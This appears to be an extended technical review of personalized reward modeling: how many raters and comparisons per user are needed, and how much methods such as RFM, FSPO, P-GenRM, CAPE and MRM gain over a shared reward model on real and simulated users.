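| VRF | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

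The PersonalLLM scores are high because each comparison was between a user's favorite and least favorite of eight responses, and users often agree on those. VRF's gain of 4.6 points over the shared model is large compared with the variation between runs. The gains of 2.0 and 1.4 points on real people's choices are less certain, because each method's results varied by 0.5 to 1.1 points from run to run.

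It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from knowing the user. On PRISM, VRF's lead over PAL was largest, at 1.9 points, when each user supplied a single comparison. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the shared bases help when data are scarce. But one comparison reveals very little about a person, so much of that lead could come from better predictions for people in general. Measuring accuracy with no comparisons from the user would help show how much, as it would for Meta Reward Modeling.

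VRF more clearly improves the predicted probabilities. Lee and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability of a choice and how often people made it, for known and new users together. On PRISM, the error was 8.4 points for the shared model and 2.7 for VRF. On Reddit TLDR, it was 13.5 for the shared model and 7.6 for VRF when known users had each supplied 100 training comparisons. With 150 comparisons each, VRF's error was slightly higher than the shared model's, at 12.2 compared with 11.6.

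## How many training users are needed and how different they must be

Every way of adapting to a new user relies on what the model learned from earlier users. A developer who can pay for 1,000 comparisons could collect one from each of 1,000 people, or 50 from each of 20. Barreto and colleagues derived an error bound that helps with this choice.

### Variation within and between raters

Suppose m people, drawn at random from a population, each make n comparisons. A model's training loss is its average loss on these mn comparisons. Its true loss is the average over the whole population and everything people might ask. A generalization bound limits the gap between the two. The usual bounds assume independent data, but 50 comparisons from one person all reflect the same tastes.

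The loss varies both within and between users. Within-user variance measures how much the loss changes from one comparison to the next for the same user. Between-user variance measures how much average loss differs between users, and it is high if the model predicts some users well and others badly. Averaging over n comparisons from one user divides the within-user variance by n but leaves the between-user variance unchanged, so reducing both requires averaging over more users.

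With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

(1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within / n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ)

Barreto and colleagues cap the loss and rescale it to between 0 and 1, so the largest possible gap is 1.

Take δ = 0.05, which makes g = 3.69, with a within-user variance of 0.04 and a between-user variance of 0.01. If 1,000 raters make one comparison each, the two variances add up to 0.05 and the bound is

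(3.69 + √(13.6 + 3,320)) / 3,000 = 0.020

If 20 raters make 50 comparisons each, the within-user part shrinks to 0.0008, but the bound is

(3.69 + √(13.6 + 14.3)) / 60 = 0.150

The table includes other ways of collecting comparisons. Its last column gives the standard deviation of the gap, √((V_within / n + V_between) / m), which is a better guide to the gap's usual size.

| Raters | Comparisons from each | Bound on the gap | Standard deviation of the gap |
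|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.150 | 0.023 |
| 20 | Unlimited | 0.148 | 0.022 |

Collecting unlimited comparisons from the same 20 people would barely improve on collecting 50 from each. However, the bound exaggerates the disadvantage of having few raters. With 20 raters it would be 0.123 even if both variances were zero, because the formula allows for rare, extreme raters whom a small sample could miss. The 20 raters are about three times worse than the 1,000 by standard deviation, compared with seven times by the bound.

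The real datasets differ in the same way. Cai and colleagues train their model on 20 Reddit TLDR annotators or about 640 PRISM participants. With the variances above, the bound is 0.149 for 100 comparisons from each TLDR annotator and 0.014 for about 22 from each PRISM participant. Using all of each annotator's roughly 3,750 comparisons would lower the TLDR bound only to 0.148.

### What the bound leaves out

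This calculation is for a single model chosen in advance. Training instead picks the model with the lowest training loss from a huge set, and some candidates will fit the sample by luck. Barreto and colleagues therefore prove a second bound, on how much worse the chosen model can be than the best candidate. It depends on N, the number of models needed so that every candidate has nearly the same loss as one of them on any comparison. The formula uses ln(2N/δ) in place of g, doubles the result and adds a small term to cover the remaining differences in loss.

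If N is a million and the variances stay the same, the second bound is about 0.10 for 1,000 raters with one comparison each. For 20 raters with 50 each it is 1.2, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. A neural network would need a far larger N. Developers can therefore use the theory to judge which way of collecting data is better, but not to decide how many raters to recruit.

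A personalized model also has a larger N than a shared one, because it can represent everything the shared model can and more. If all users have the same tastes, this extra flexibility requires more data and brings no benefit. If they disagree, the best personalized model may have a much lower loss than the best shared one, which can easily justify the extra data.

The true loss can be large even when the gap between it and the training loss is small. For example, a model that gives every response the same reward cannot predict which response a user prefers. Its loss is 0.69 on every comparison before rescaling, so its training loss exactly equals its true loss, even with one rater.

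The first bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a different rater, but a model cannot learn to adapt from such data because it needs at least two comparisons from the same person, one for the support set and one for the query set. Methods that fit each rater's weights directly, without splitting the data, have the same problem. Any feature on which the two responses differ can explain a single choice if its weight has the right sign, so one comparison cannot show which features matter.

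Collecting two comparisons per rater raises the bound only from 0.020 to 0.024, but realistic support sets raise it more. To apply their theory to new users, Barreto and colleagues treat adaptation as part of the model, which draws a separate support set from a user before predicting that user's choice. If each rater supplies ten support comparisons and one query comparison, 1,000 comparisons cover only 90 raters, and the bound rises to 0.079 with the same variances. Using each of the 11 comparisons in turn as the query would reverse some of this increase.

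### Learning features from raters who disagree

Barreto and colleagues propose a reward-feature model (RFM), which learns shared features and every rater's weights together during training, then fits only the weights for a new user. The features come from Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model whose final layer they replaced with one output per feature.

Each simulated user liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties, such as length or the share of vowels, which allows 8,192 different users. All users had the same probability, p, of liking each property, and this controlled how much they disagreed. At p = 0.5, two users agreed on half of the properties on average, and at p = 0.94, on 88%. Barreto and colleagues trained on 20 to 100 users and tested on 500 others, usually adapting to each with 30 comparisons from that user.

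RFM's accuracy for new users rose with the number of raters, as the theory predicts. However, Barreto and colleagues trained for longer when there were more raters, so that each rater labeled about the same number of comparisons. Larger groups therefore supplied more labels in total, and the experiment does not show how best to divide a fixed number of labels among raters. The standard setup also had 60 raters label about 3,200 comparisons each, far more than a real person would.

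As disagreement increased, the shared reward model became much less accurate. RFM lost almost no accuracy, as long as it learned at least 32 features, more than twice the number of properties that defined the users. In another test, the raters disagreed with one another more or less than the new users did. This mismatch reduced both models' accuracy, but the shared model's fell far more.

In a control experiment, Barreto and colleagues tested whether the features have to be learned from data that record who made each comparison. They took the shared reward model, which had been trained without rater identities, and refitted its last layer to ten comparisons from each new user. The refitted model scored 62.9%, about the same as the 62.6% it scored without adaptation and well below RFM's 70.5%.

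This may be because p was 0.7 in this experiment, so the average user had the same mild liking for all 13 properties. A shared model can predict the average choice from the properties' total without distinguishing, say, vowels from adverbs. Refitting the last layer cannot recover a distinction that the rest of the network never learned. The control was also at a disadvantage because it had to fit 1,024 weights from ten comparisons, while RFM had to fit 32. A shared model with only 32 features would have made a cleaner comparison.

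Barreto and colleagues also tried much smaller groups of raters, using existing reward models as the users. They trained on seven or nine of them and tested on the one left out, with 50 comparisons for adaptation. RFM matched or beat both the shared model and the refitted one in most cases. These reward models often agree with one another, so the test included only comparisons on which at least three of them disagreed with the majority.

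### When users are different enough

A model trained on a thousand raters with identical tastes would learn nothing about how people differ. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, May 2026) proposed an exact condition for when users are diverse enough, for rewards of the same form as in RFM.

Suppose the features are conciseness and warmth, and every user weights them equally, with w = (1, 1). A faulty model overstates the conciseness of some response by 1 and understates its warmth by 1, so its feature error is e = (1, −1). The two mistakes cancel in every user's reward:

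w · e = 1 − 1 = 0

No amount of data from these users would expose the error. Now suppose half of the users have the weights (1, −1) instead, meaning they like concise responses and dislike warm ones. Their reward for this response is wrong by 2, so the average squared error across all users is 2. Their choices will reveal the mistake.

Kang requires this average squared error to stay above some positive level for every faulty set of features that would change which response the model recommends, even when the users' weights are almost exactly right. The condition holds if the users' weights span every direction, so that no feature error cancels out for everyone. This takes at least as many users as features, so the 13 properties in the RFM experiments would need at least 13 raters. Twenty raters drawn at random from a population with plenty of disagreement would almost certainly be enough.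 The four types of user in UF-P-4 span at most four directions, however many users a researcher samples from them.

The theorem concerns a system that learns as it is used. In each round, a random user sends a prompt, the system offers some responses, the user picks one, and the system refits its reward model. Regret is the reward a user loses when the model's top-ranked response is not the user's real favorite. Kang proves that if the diversity condition holds, the total regret of a simple learner stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If the condition fails, total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds for every learner in a broad class. For a model trained once on existing data, the number of comparisons needed to reduce expected regret to ε grows only as log(1/ε).

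Several assumptions lie behind these results:

- The same finite set of users appears throughout, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model or its extension to more than two responses.
- The set of possible reward models is compact, which roughly means that it is bounded and includes its own limits, and rewards vary continuously.
- For practically every prompt, each user's favorite response beats every other possible response by at least a fixed margin.

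The margin is hard to believe for text, because moving one comma usually produces a response the user would like just as much. Kang defends it by arguing that people's judgments of near-ties are unreliable anyway.

Kang describes diversity as both necessary and sufficient, but under these assumptions the diversity condition always holds. If it failed, there would be a sequence of pairs of reward models whose rewards for these users became increasingly similar while their recommendations kept differing by a fixed amount of regret. By compactness, some of these pairs would approach a limit in which the rewards were identical but the recommendations still differed, which is impossible when every user has a clear favorite. The result for existing data is consistent with this, since its proof uses only the listed assumptions and no diversity condition.

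In the example, if every user has the weights (1, 1), the faulty features leave everyone's reward unchanged, so they don't affect recommendations or cause regret. The error does harm when a new user has the weights (1, −1). The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that all users are present from the start. The useful part of Kang's analysis for few-shot adaptation is therefore the spanning requirement. Features learned from one group can be trusted for a new user whose tastes are a combination of tastes in that group, but they may be wrong for anyone else.

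Kang's simulations used ten users and ten features, and each of the three online runs lasted 400,000 rounds. Most of the regret came at the start, and then it almost stopped growing, as the theorem predicts. In the best run, the last mistake came after 102,781 rounds, or about 10,000 comparisons per user. In another, the model still made occasional mistakes after 379,000 rounds. Even with a fixed limit on regret, learning can require far more data than any chatbot user would supply. All three runs used the same diverse population, so they do not show what happens without diversity.

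### Building a population from language models

Recruiting hundreds of people who differ in the right ways is expensive, so Singh and colleagues used language models to create the training users for FSPO, which learns to respond to a new user from a few labeled examples. They borrowed the idea from robotics, where engineers train a robot in many randomly varied simulations so that the real world resembles one more variation.

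For Roleplay, their main test, they started with combinations of age, gender and location and had a language model write 30 personas for each, 1,500 in all. GPT-4o wrote some questions that anyone might ask and others for people with a particular trait, such as retirement questions for older users. To get varied answers, they asked a model for several viewpoints on a question, then had it write a response from each. For a question about learning to cook, the viewpoints might include watching videos, using a recipe book and taking a class.

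Short personas often did not make clear which response the person would prefer. For example, a persona that omitted diet could lead the labeling model to choose a vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. When GPT-4o could not decide, it picked a response at random and added a matching detail to the persona. The system then relabeled that persona's comparisons using the fuller description. It showed each pair in both orders and dropped those where the order changed the answer.

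Because the choices are random, a persona can have almost any mix of tastes, which keeps the personas from all being stereotypes. The randomness may also make the population less realistic. In real people, one taste often predicts another, and a model that adapts from eight examples depends on these correlations. Randomly assigned tastes are uncorrelated unless the labeling model adds correlations.

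Singh and colleagues also wanted the personas to overlap, so that what the model learned from one would help with another. They regenerated the data when personas disagreed too much. But when two types of user often agreed, Kobalczyk and colleagues' model learned to tell them apart less well.

Measurements of the data support two of the design choices. Singh and colleagues used an embedding model to score how similar ten responses to the same question were. Average similarity was 0.94 when they sampled repeatedly from Llama 3.2 3B at a high-randomness setting, 0.78 when they conditioned the responses on viewpoints, and 0.71 when they also used several different models. Filling in the personas made GPT-4o's labels more consistent. When it labeled the same comparison repeatedly, the average entropy of its answers fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, which is roughly like going from giving the same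 answer two-thirds of the time to 97% of the time.

Neither measurement shows that these choices improved the trained model. Singh and colleagues don't report training FSPO on the less varied responses or the unfinished personas, which would test this. They did vary the amount of data per persona, and FSPO's win rate over the original Llama model was 70.1% with a tenth of the data, 69.5% with a quarter, 78.3% with half and 82.6% with all of it. With a quarter or less, FSPO did no better than the model trained without users' examples, which won 72.4%. More comparisons per persona helped, but the number of personas stayed the same, so the experiment can't show whether adding personas would have helped more.

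### Testing the synthetic population on real people

Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people through Prolific, a service for finding study participants, with equal numbers from each gender and continent. Each person first chose between two responses to each of nine questions. FSPO used these choices to personalize its answers to 11 further questions, and the participants compared those answers with a baseline model's. They preferred FSPO's answers 68.2% of the time over the original Llama model's and 72.3% of the time over those of a model trained to imitate varied responses from the synthetic data.

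To control for some superficial differences, Singh and colleagues matched the average length of the responses, removed formatting such as bullet points, and ensured both responses covered the same number of viewpoints. They also chose the questions, all of which were harmless requests for recommendations. The results therefore do not cover the political and moral disagreements that PRISM was designed to capture, or questions that people would have thought of themselves.

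People's preference for FSPO over these two baselines also doesn't prove that FSPO learned what each person likes. Neither baseline was trained on the contrasts between preferred and rejected responses in the synthetic data. In the simulated tests, a model trained on such contrasts with no information about the user beat the original model 72.4% of the time, so responses that were better for everyone could explain all of the 68.2%. Showing participants some answers that FSPO had personalized for somebody else would have tested this. If they had liked those answers just as much, their own nine choices would have made no difference.

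## How many comparisons a new user must supply

Each participant in Singh and colleagues' study made nine choices before FSPO personalized anything for them. Other systems require three to 50 comparisons. The number a system needs depends on how many ways its users differ, how consistently they answer, and how much each comparison reveals.

### A minimum from information theory

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among four equally likely types of user has two. An either-or answer can remove at most one bit, and it removes less if people sometimes answer out of character. If a user's answer matches their type 75% of the time, a comparison supplies at most

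1 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.189 bits

Telling four types apart therefore takes at least 11 comparisons (2 / 0.189 = 10.6, rounded up). The table gives the minimum for other cases. Its last column covers Barreto and colleagues' simulated users, who like or dislike each of 13 properties.

| How often answers match the type | Bits per comparison, at most | 4 types | 16 types | 8,192 types |
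|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.000 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 4 | 8 | 25 |
| 75% | 0.189 | 11 | 22 | 69 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 69 | 138 | 448 |

A system needs more than the minimum number of comparisons to be reliably right. Suppose two either-or traits define the four types, and a system asks five questions about each trait and goes with the majority answer. If the user's answers are consistent with their traits 75% of the time, the system would get both traits right only 80% of the time after ten questions, and it would need 18 questions to reach 90%.

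The minimum also assumes that every question divides the types evenly. If half the questions get the same answer from everyone, a new user must supply 22 comparisons instead of 11. The questions that people answer most consistently are often the least useful. In the Bradley–Terry model, 75% consistency corresponds to a reward gap of 1.1. A wider gap makes the answers more consistent, but if the gap is wide because one response is plainly better, every type of user will choose it.

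Many methods fit a weight for each feature instead of picking a type. For logistic regression with d weights and n comparisons, a standard approximation for the extra loss from estimating the weights is d/(2n), when n is well above d. With two weights, as in MRM, ten comparisons give an extra loss of about 0.1, which is small compared with the loss of 0.69 from giving each option a 50% chance. A model with 32 weights would need 160 comparisons to do as well. The approximation assumes no prior information about the weights, so a good starting point from earlier users can lower these numbers.

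Both calculations depend on how many independent ways users differ. Thirteen unrelated yes-or-no preferences produce 8,192 types of user but only 13 bits of uncertainty. If people who want detail usually want worked examples too, the system can learn about both preferences from one answer, and the user can supply fewer comparisons.

### Accuracy as comparisons accumulate

The steepest reported improvement came from *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which trained a language model to read a user's earlier comparisons and write out what that person seems to want in the current situation. The model turns this description into a weighted list of criteria and uses them to score each response. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested it with one to four comparisons per user on data from 131 Chatbot Arena users.

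| Comparisons from each user | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 64.6% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 72.5% | 1.6 |

Zhang and colleagues argue that one choice may be a one-off and two cannot establish a pattern, while three are enough to check whether a person is consistent. They used three in all their other experiments. But the table is weak evidence for a threshold at three. The standard errors are large enough that a fourth comparison could plausibly add a few points. They also trained a separate model for each number of comparisons, so the table compares four models and does not show how one model responds to more comparisons.

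P-GenRM's low starting point also exaggerates its improvement. With one or two comparisons, it scored below the 67.2% of an ordinary shared reward model, which was trained on data from the same population but had no information about the user. Much of P-GenRM's later gain only closed this gap.

Zhang and colleagues also raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.9% without asking users for anything more. They had the model evaluate each pair 16 times from the user's own three comparisons and 8 times from the histories of similar users, then averaged the scores. Accuracy was only 66.9% when the model used the eight similar users alone, so they could not replace the user's own history.

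RFM, the model from Barreto and colleagues, needed more comparisons. With ten from each simulated user, it predicted about 70% of their choices correctly. Barreto and colleagues consider 30 enough to adapt the model well, and versions with 32 or more features improved only slightly as users supplied more. Nonlinear reward models given the same ten comparisons did poorly, probably because they had too many parameters to fit.

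For real people, the best evidence comes from PRISM and Reddit TLDR. Cai and colleagues varied the number of comparisons each new user supplied and found that accuracy rose steadily with that number for every method. When users supplied few comparisons, GPO and VPL, which take the comparisons as input, did better than methods that fit new parameters for each person. LoRe, one of the latter, improved noticeably only when users supplied more. MRM also fits parameters for each person, but only two, starting from learned values, and it was the most accurate method at every number of comparisons.

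Lee and colleagues varied the number of comparisons per user from one to nine on PRISM, and VRF was the most accurate method at every number. With three to five comparisons from a user, it was also better than the other methods at picking a response for that person from a set of candidates. Singh and colleagues tested FSPO with four and eight comparisons, and it beat a shared model only with eight.

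### Why three and thirty can both be right

A system can predict many of a person's choices before it has worked out all of their tastes. Suppose a user's choices depend equally on 13 unrelated properties, and a model has learned the user's taste for k of them. If the total effect of the properties roughly follows a normal distribution, the model's accuracy will be

½ + arcsin(√(k/13)) / π

This gives 59% for one property, 69% for four and 76% for seven. Identifying one of the 8,192 simulated users takes at least 13 error-free answers, but RFM can predict 70% of a user's choices from ten answers.

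Each of those simulated users also had tastes that were unrelated to one another by design, so knowing that a user liked long responses did not help the model predict whether they liked adverbs. P-GenRM's users were real people, whose tastes are often correlated, and it started from a language model that had already learned many of these correlations from text.

On Chatbot Arena, each comparison also includes a prompt the visitor wrote, so three comparisons provide three prompts as well as three choices. A prompt about debugging code or planning a wedding can reveal more about the visitor than which response they picked. The limit of one bit per comparison applies only to the choice. A label-swap test on P-GenRM would show how much of its accuracy depends on the choices.

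Finally, a curve can flatten because the method cannot make use of more data, even if the data still contain useful information. P-GenRM stopped improving after three comparisons on one dataset, but a different method might have learned more from a fourth.

### Calculating which question to ask next

A system that can choose its questions can learn more from each answer. It usually chooses them by expected information gain, an estimate of how much an answer will reduce uncertainty about the user. In the earlier example of four equally likely types with 75% consistency, the system could ask a question on which types 1 and 2 prefer response A while types 3 and 4 prefer response B.

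1. The system predicts the answer. Here A and B each have a 50% chance.
2. It works out what it would believe after each answer, using Bayes' rule. After A, types 1 and 2 would each have a probability of 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.5 = 0.375, and types 3 and 4 would each have 0.125.
3. It measures the uncertainty that would remain. These probabilities have an entropy of 1.811 bits, and the result after B is the same.
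4. It subtracts the average remaining uncertainty from the current 2 bits, which gives a gain of 0.189 bits.

The system repeats this for every candidate question and asks the one with the largest gain. A question would yield 0.143 bits if only type 1 preferred A, and nothing if all four types agreed.

Suppose the user picks A. Another question that separates types 1 and 2 from types 3 and 4 would now provide only 0.143 bits of information, because the first answer makes the second easier to predict. A question that separates types 1 and 3 from types 2 and 4 would still provide 0.189 bits, so the system asks that one. It would have asked the same question if the user had picked B. A fixed list of two questions would therefore work equally well here. Adapting to earlier answers helps only when those answers change which question is best.

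Poddar and colleagues halved the number of questions in their robot experiments by using VPL's user code to choose which ones to ask. The code is a distribution, so a system can give the encoder each possible answer to a question and check how much the distribution narrows. This works only if the distribution's width reflects real uncertainty, and it may not when VPL is trained without a penalty on the code. If the code has collapsed, the distribution is the same whatever the user answers, so every question appears useless.

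### A new user as a mixture of earlier ones

In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) applied expected information gain to pictures of app screens instead of written responses. Twenty people judged the same 600 pairs of screens designed by language models. On average, two people agreed on 62% of the pairs.

The system represents a new user as a weighted mixture of earlier users. All earlier users start with equal weight, and each answer from the new user raises the weight of those who would probably have answered the same way. To predict a choice between two new screens, the system finds the 100 most similar pairs in its data. It then averages the earlier users' judgments of those pairs, giving more weight to closer matches and to users who resemble the new user.

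Peng and colleagues treated each of the 20 people in turn as the new user and the other 19 as earlier users. Accuracy was 61.1% before the new user answered any comparisons and 62.1% after eight chosen comparisons, so nearly all of the accuracy came from the earlier users' judgments.

Eight answers are few for picking out one of 19 equally likely people. That takes 4.2 bits, and eight answers worth 0.189 bits each would supply 1.5. Participants could also say whether a screen was "better" or "much better", which might have added information, but they used the scale very differently. One person gave a mild preference in 6% of judgments and another in 99.5%.

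In a live test with 12 new people, the system used eight answers from each person to choose among 16 newly generated screens. Its choices won 60% of their comparisons with the alternatives. When a language model chose from the same 16 using the person's written description of their tastes, its choices won 51%. Peng and colleagues did not include a version that gave every earlier user equal weight in the live test. That version was almost as accurate in the first experiment, so the eight answers may have contributed little to the live result.

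### Asking about criteria instead of responses

Comparing two responses is an indirect way to find out whether someone wants a conversational tone. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAPE, a system that asks users about such preferences directly. The user replies on a scale from 1 (strongly avoid) to 5 (strongly prefer), or expresses no preference. With six possible replies, an answer can carry up to 2.6 bits, compared with one bit for a choice between two responses. However, users have to know what they want before seeing any examples.

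CAPE first learns from the complete profiles of earlier users which preferences tend to go together. A new user then answers five questions. After each answer, CAPE updates its predictions for all 15 criteria, including those the questions don't cover. In one example, a user rejects a conversational tone, so CAPE predicts a preference for formality and selects a question about formal definitions next. A separate language model then writes a response to fit the predicted profile.

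The tests used simulated users with problems in medicine, mathematics, and social and commonsense reasoning. Users cared about only two to four criteria on average. In the results below, a score of 0% matches a response written with no information about the user's preferences, and 100% matches one written from the user's true profile. The reinforcement learning baseline is an eight-billion-parameter language model trained to ask questions, with the quality of the final response as its reward.

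| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average profile, no questions | 73.2% | 74.3% | 82.1% | 72.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, 5 questions | 71.4% | 76.2% | 71.3% | 55.2% |
| CAPE, 5 questions | 77.4% | 80.1% | 87.3% | 78.2% |

Bose and colleagues report that CAPE needed 2.5 times fewer questions than reinforcement learning in mathematics, 7 times fewer in medicine and over 15 times fewer in the other two domains. These ratios mostly reflect a weak baseline. In three of the four domains, reinforcement learning did worse than the average profile, which requires no questions. CAPE scored 4 to 6 points higher than the average profile after five questions.

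CAPE did as well with six random questions as with five chosen ones, so choosing the questions saved very little. It closed 24% of the gap between the average profile and the user's true profile with five chosen questions, and 21% with five random ones. The learned links between preferences mattered much more. Without them, asking more questions barely improved on the average profile, because most questions concerned something the user didn't care about and the answers gave no information about the user's other preferences.

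### Finding the best response to a single prompt

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) describes UserAlign, a system with a narrower goal. It generates 20 text responses or 40 images for one prompt and uses comparisons to find the user's favorite. It doesn't learn from other users, and it starts again with each new prompt.

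UserAlign assumes that the user's reward for a response is a weighted sum of the numbers in the response's embedding, 64 of them for text. It keeps track of every set of weights that fits the user's answers so far. In each round, it takes the response with the highest reward under the best-fitting weights and pairs it with the response that could beat it by the widest margin under any of the remaining weights. The user's choice rules out all the weights that predicted the opposite. UserAlign stops when this margin falls below a threshold.

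This procedure needs few comparisons because it assumes every answer is correct. Pădurean and colleagues also describe a version that allows for mistakes and finds a nearly optimal response with 95% probability, but it needs many more comparisons. In UserAlign, one careless answer can permanently rule out the user's true weights. With 64 weights and only ten comparisons, other weights will usually still fit all the answers, so no contradiction reveals the mistake.

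The study tested the system with 960 people recruited online. The table shows how often participants who followed their own tastes preferred the selected response to the language or image model's default response. A response picked at random won 42% to 44% of the time.

| How the system chose pairs | Food, 5 comparisons | Food, 10 | Images, 10 | Images, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 73.3% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
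| UserAlign | 79.2% | 85.8% | 79.8% | 82.4% |

For the food questions, five chosen comparisons did at least as well as ten random ones. For images, the differences were smaller than the standard errors of 3 to 4 points on each figure. The advantage of chosen comparisons was larger when participants acted out a written persona, reaching 8.5 points for images and 11 for food with the larger number of comparisons.

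A simple knockout might do about as well as UserAlign. In a knockout, a person compares two responses, then compares the winner with a new response, and so on. Five comparisons would find their favorite of six responses. If the person is consistent and the default response is of similar quality to the six, their favorite should beat the default six times in seven, or 86% of the time. Real people would do worse because they are less consistent, but Pădurean and colleagues did not test a knockout with their participants.

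### When to stop asking

A system can stop asking questions when even the best remaining one would reveal too little to justify the user's time. This rule can still waste questions. If the only two user types still plausible would prefer the same response, the system doesn't need to find out which type the user is. UserAlign avoids this by stopping once no other response could turn out to be clearly better. When a reward model has to work for all of a user's prompts, the system could similarly stop once new answers rarely change which responses the model predicts the user will prefer on a sample of typical prompts.

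VRF's estimate of its own uncertainty is less suitable as a stopping signal. In examples from Lee and colleagues, the average standard deviation was 0.75 for a consistent user with three comparisons and 0.56 for a user with ten comparisons that were more varied. But the standard deviation shrinks with every added comparison, even a contradictory one, so it would eventually fall below any fixed threshold even for a user who answered at random.

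Developers can measure the value of each extra comparison by having the system predict the user's choice before adding the comparison to the support set, then recording whether the prediction was right. Averaging the results over many new users gives the accuracy after zero, one, two or more comparisons, without requiring any additional answers. The test comparisons should be chosen at random, because the answers to questions picked for their information gain are the hardest to predict.

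For a model that has already learned from many users, about ten comparisons is a sensible number to try first. RFM and FSPO both worked well with eight to ten, and in UserAlign, going from five to ten still helped participants on the food questions. P-GenRM's result is a reason to check whether three are enough. If accuracy is still rising at ten, the system can ask for more, up to about 30. People with unusual tastes may need the extra comparisons even when the average user does not.

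The length of the responses may matter more to users than the number of comparisons. Peng and colleagues estimate that eight pairs of app screens take two to three minutes. Eight of FSPO's comparisons contain at least 4,000 words, which would take about 17 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A setup questionnaire would need much shorter responses, or direct questions about criteria instead of comparisons. Alternatively, a chatbot could occasionally offer two answers to a user's question and collect the ten comparisons over several days.

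## How much adaptation gains over one shared reward model

On real people's choices, adapting to new users has usually raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points over a shared reward model. On simulated users, the gain can reach 25 points. Much of the gap between these results comes from which comparisons researchers chose for the tests.

### Small gains on real people

Cai and colleagues compared methods on new users from PRISM and Reddit TLDR, averaging results over 20 random splits of users into known and new. The two TLDR columns differ in how many comparisons each known user supplied for training. Ryan and colleagues' SynthesizeMe, which writes a description of the user and selects useful examples, is combined here with a fine-tuned reward model.

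| Method | PRISM | Reddit TLDR, 100 each | Reddit TLDR, 150 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward without further training | 59.5% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Shared reward model | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| GPO | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| SynthesizeMe | 64.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| MRM | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
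| MRM with newer embeddings | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

The bottom row uses embeddings from a newer version of Skywork-Reward than the shared model does, so comparing the two is not fair. Without further training, the newer version is 0.6 points better than the older one on PRISM and 1.9 points better on Reddit TLDR, so a shared model built on it would probably improve as well. With the older embeddings, MRM leads the shared model by 0.7 points on PRISM and by 1.2 or 1.3 on Reddit TLDR. Variation between splits is too small to explain these leads. However, all 20 splits reuse the same people, and Reddit TLDR has only 40.

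Learning what the whole population likes improved accuracy much more than adapting to individual users. Training a shared model on the participants' comparisons raised accuracy over the original Skywork-Reward by 4.7 points on PRISM and about 5 on Reddit TLDR. Adaptation added roughly a seventh as much on PRISM and a quarter as much on Reddit TLDR.

The gains are no larger for people whose comparisons were in the training data. For them, MRM beat the shared model by 0.5 points on PRISM and 0.9 on Reddit TLDR, so the small gains are not specific to new users. Lee and colleagues' VRF also made modest gains for new users, of 1.4 points on PRISM and 2.0 on Reddit TLDR.

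On the harder PRISM comparisons that Ryan and colleagues selected, a shared model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.3%, while VPL scored 58.2%, GPO 56.5% and PAL 54.2%. But the shared model had far more training data. It needs no history from each user, so they could train it on the unfiltered datasets, with 43,532 training examples from PRISM and 23,025 from Chatbot Arena. The personalized models used filtered data, with 280 training users from PRISM and only 23 from Chatbot Arena.

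They also added user information to the shared model, which is a fairer test. They tried three sizes of Llama on both datasets, adding a written description with or without examples. The changes in accuracy ranged from −2.5 to +1.4 points, all within the margin of error.

P-GenRM, a model from Zhang and colleagues that describes a user's tastes in writing before scoring responses, has the largest reported gains in these comparisons. With 8 billion parameters, it scored 65.3% on PRISM, compared with 63.3% for a shared model, and it led by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena. Averaging 24 evaluations of each pair raised its PRISM score to 68.1%. The shared model scores responses without first reasoning in text, so P-GenRM's lead combines the benefits of reasoning and of using information about the user.

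A smaller experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to separating the two. They used o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, on a sample of PRISM.

| Information about the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.4% |
| Demographics | 63.3% |
| A persona that o3 infers first | 64.0% |
| The user's own statement of how an AI should respond | 64.2% |
| Persona, statement and the user's ratings of which qualities matter | 66.2% |

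Inferring a persona gained 1.6 points, about as much as giving o3 the user's own statement. Combining both with the ratings more than doubled the gain, so a system that can ask people what they want shouldn't rely on their comparisons alone.

P-GenRM's accuracy depends on whose history it is given. As on Chatbot Arena, its accuracy on PRISM fell when it had only the histories of eight similar users, to 57.7%. This is well below the shared model's accuracy, which suggests that the wrong history harms P-GenRM's predictions. The drop therefore overstates how much the right history helps.

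### Large gains on simulated users

Wang and colleagues compared many of the same methods on simulated users who each supplied four comparisons. The table gives results for their 0.5B language model.

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| VPL | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
| GPO | 50.5% | 55.4% | 50.3% |
| SPL | 52.7% | 58.8% | 50.2% |
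| In-context conditioning | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| MRM | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

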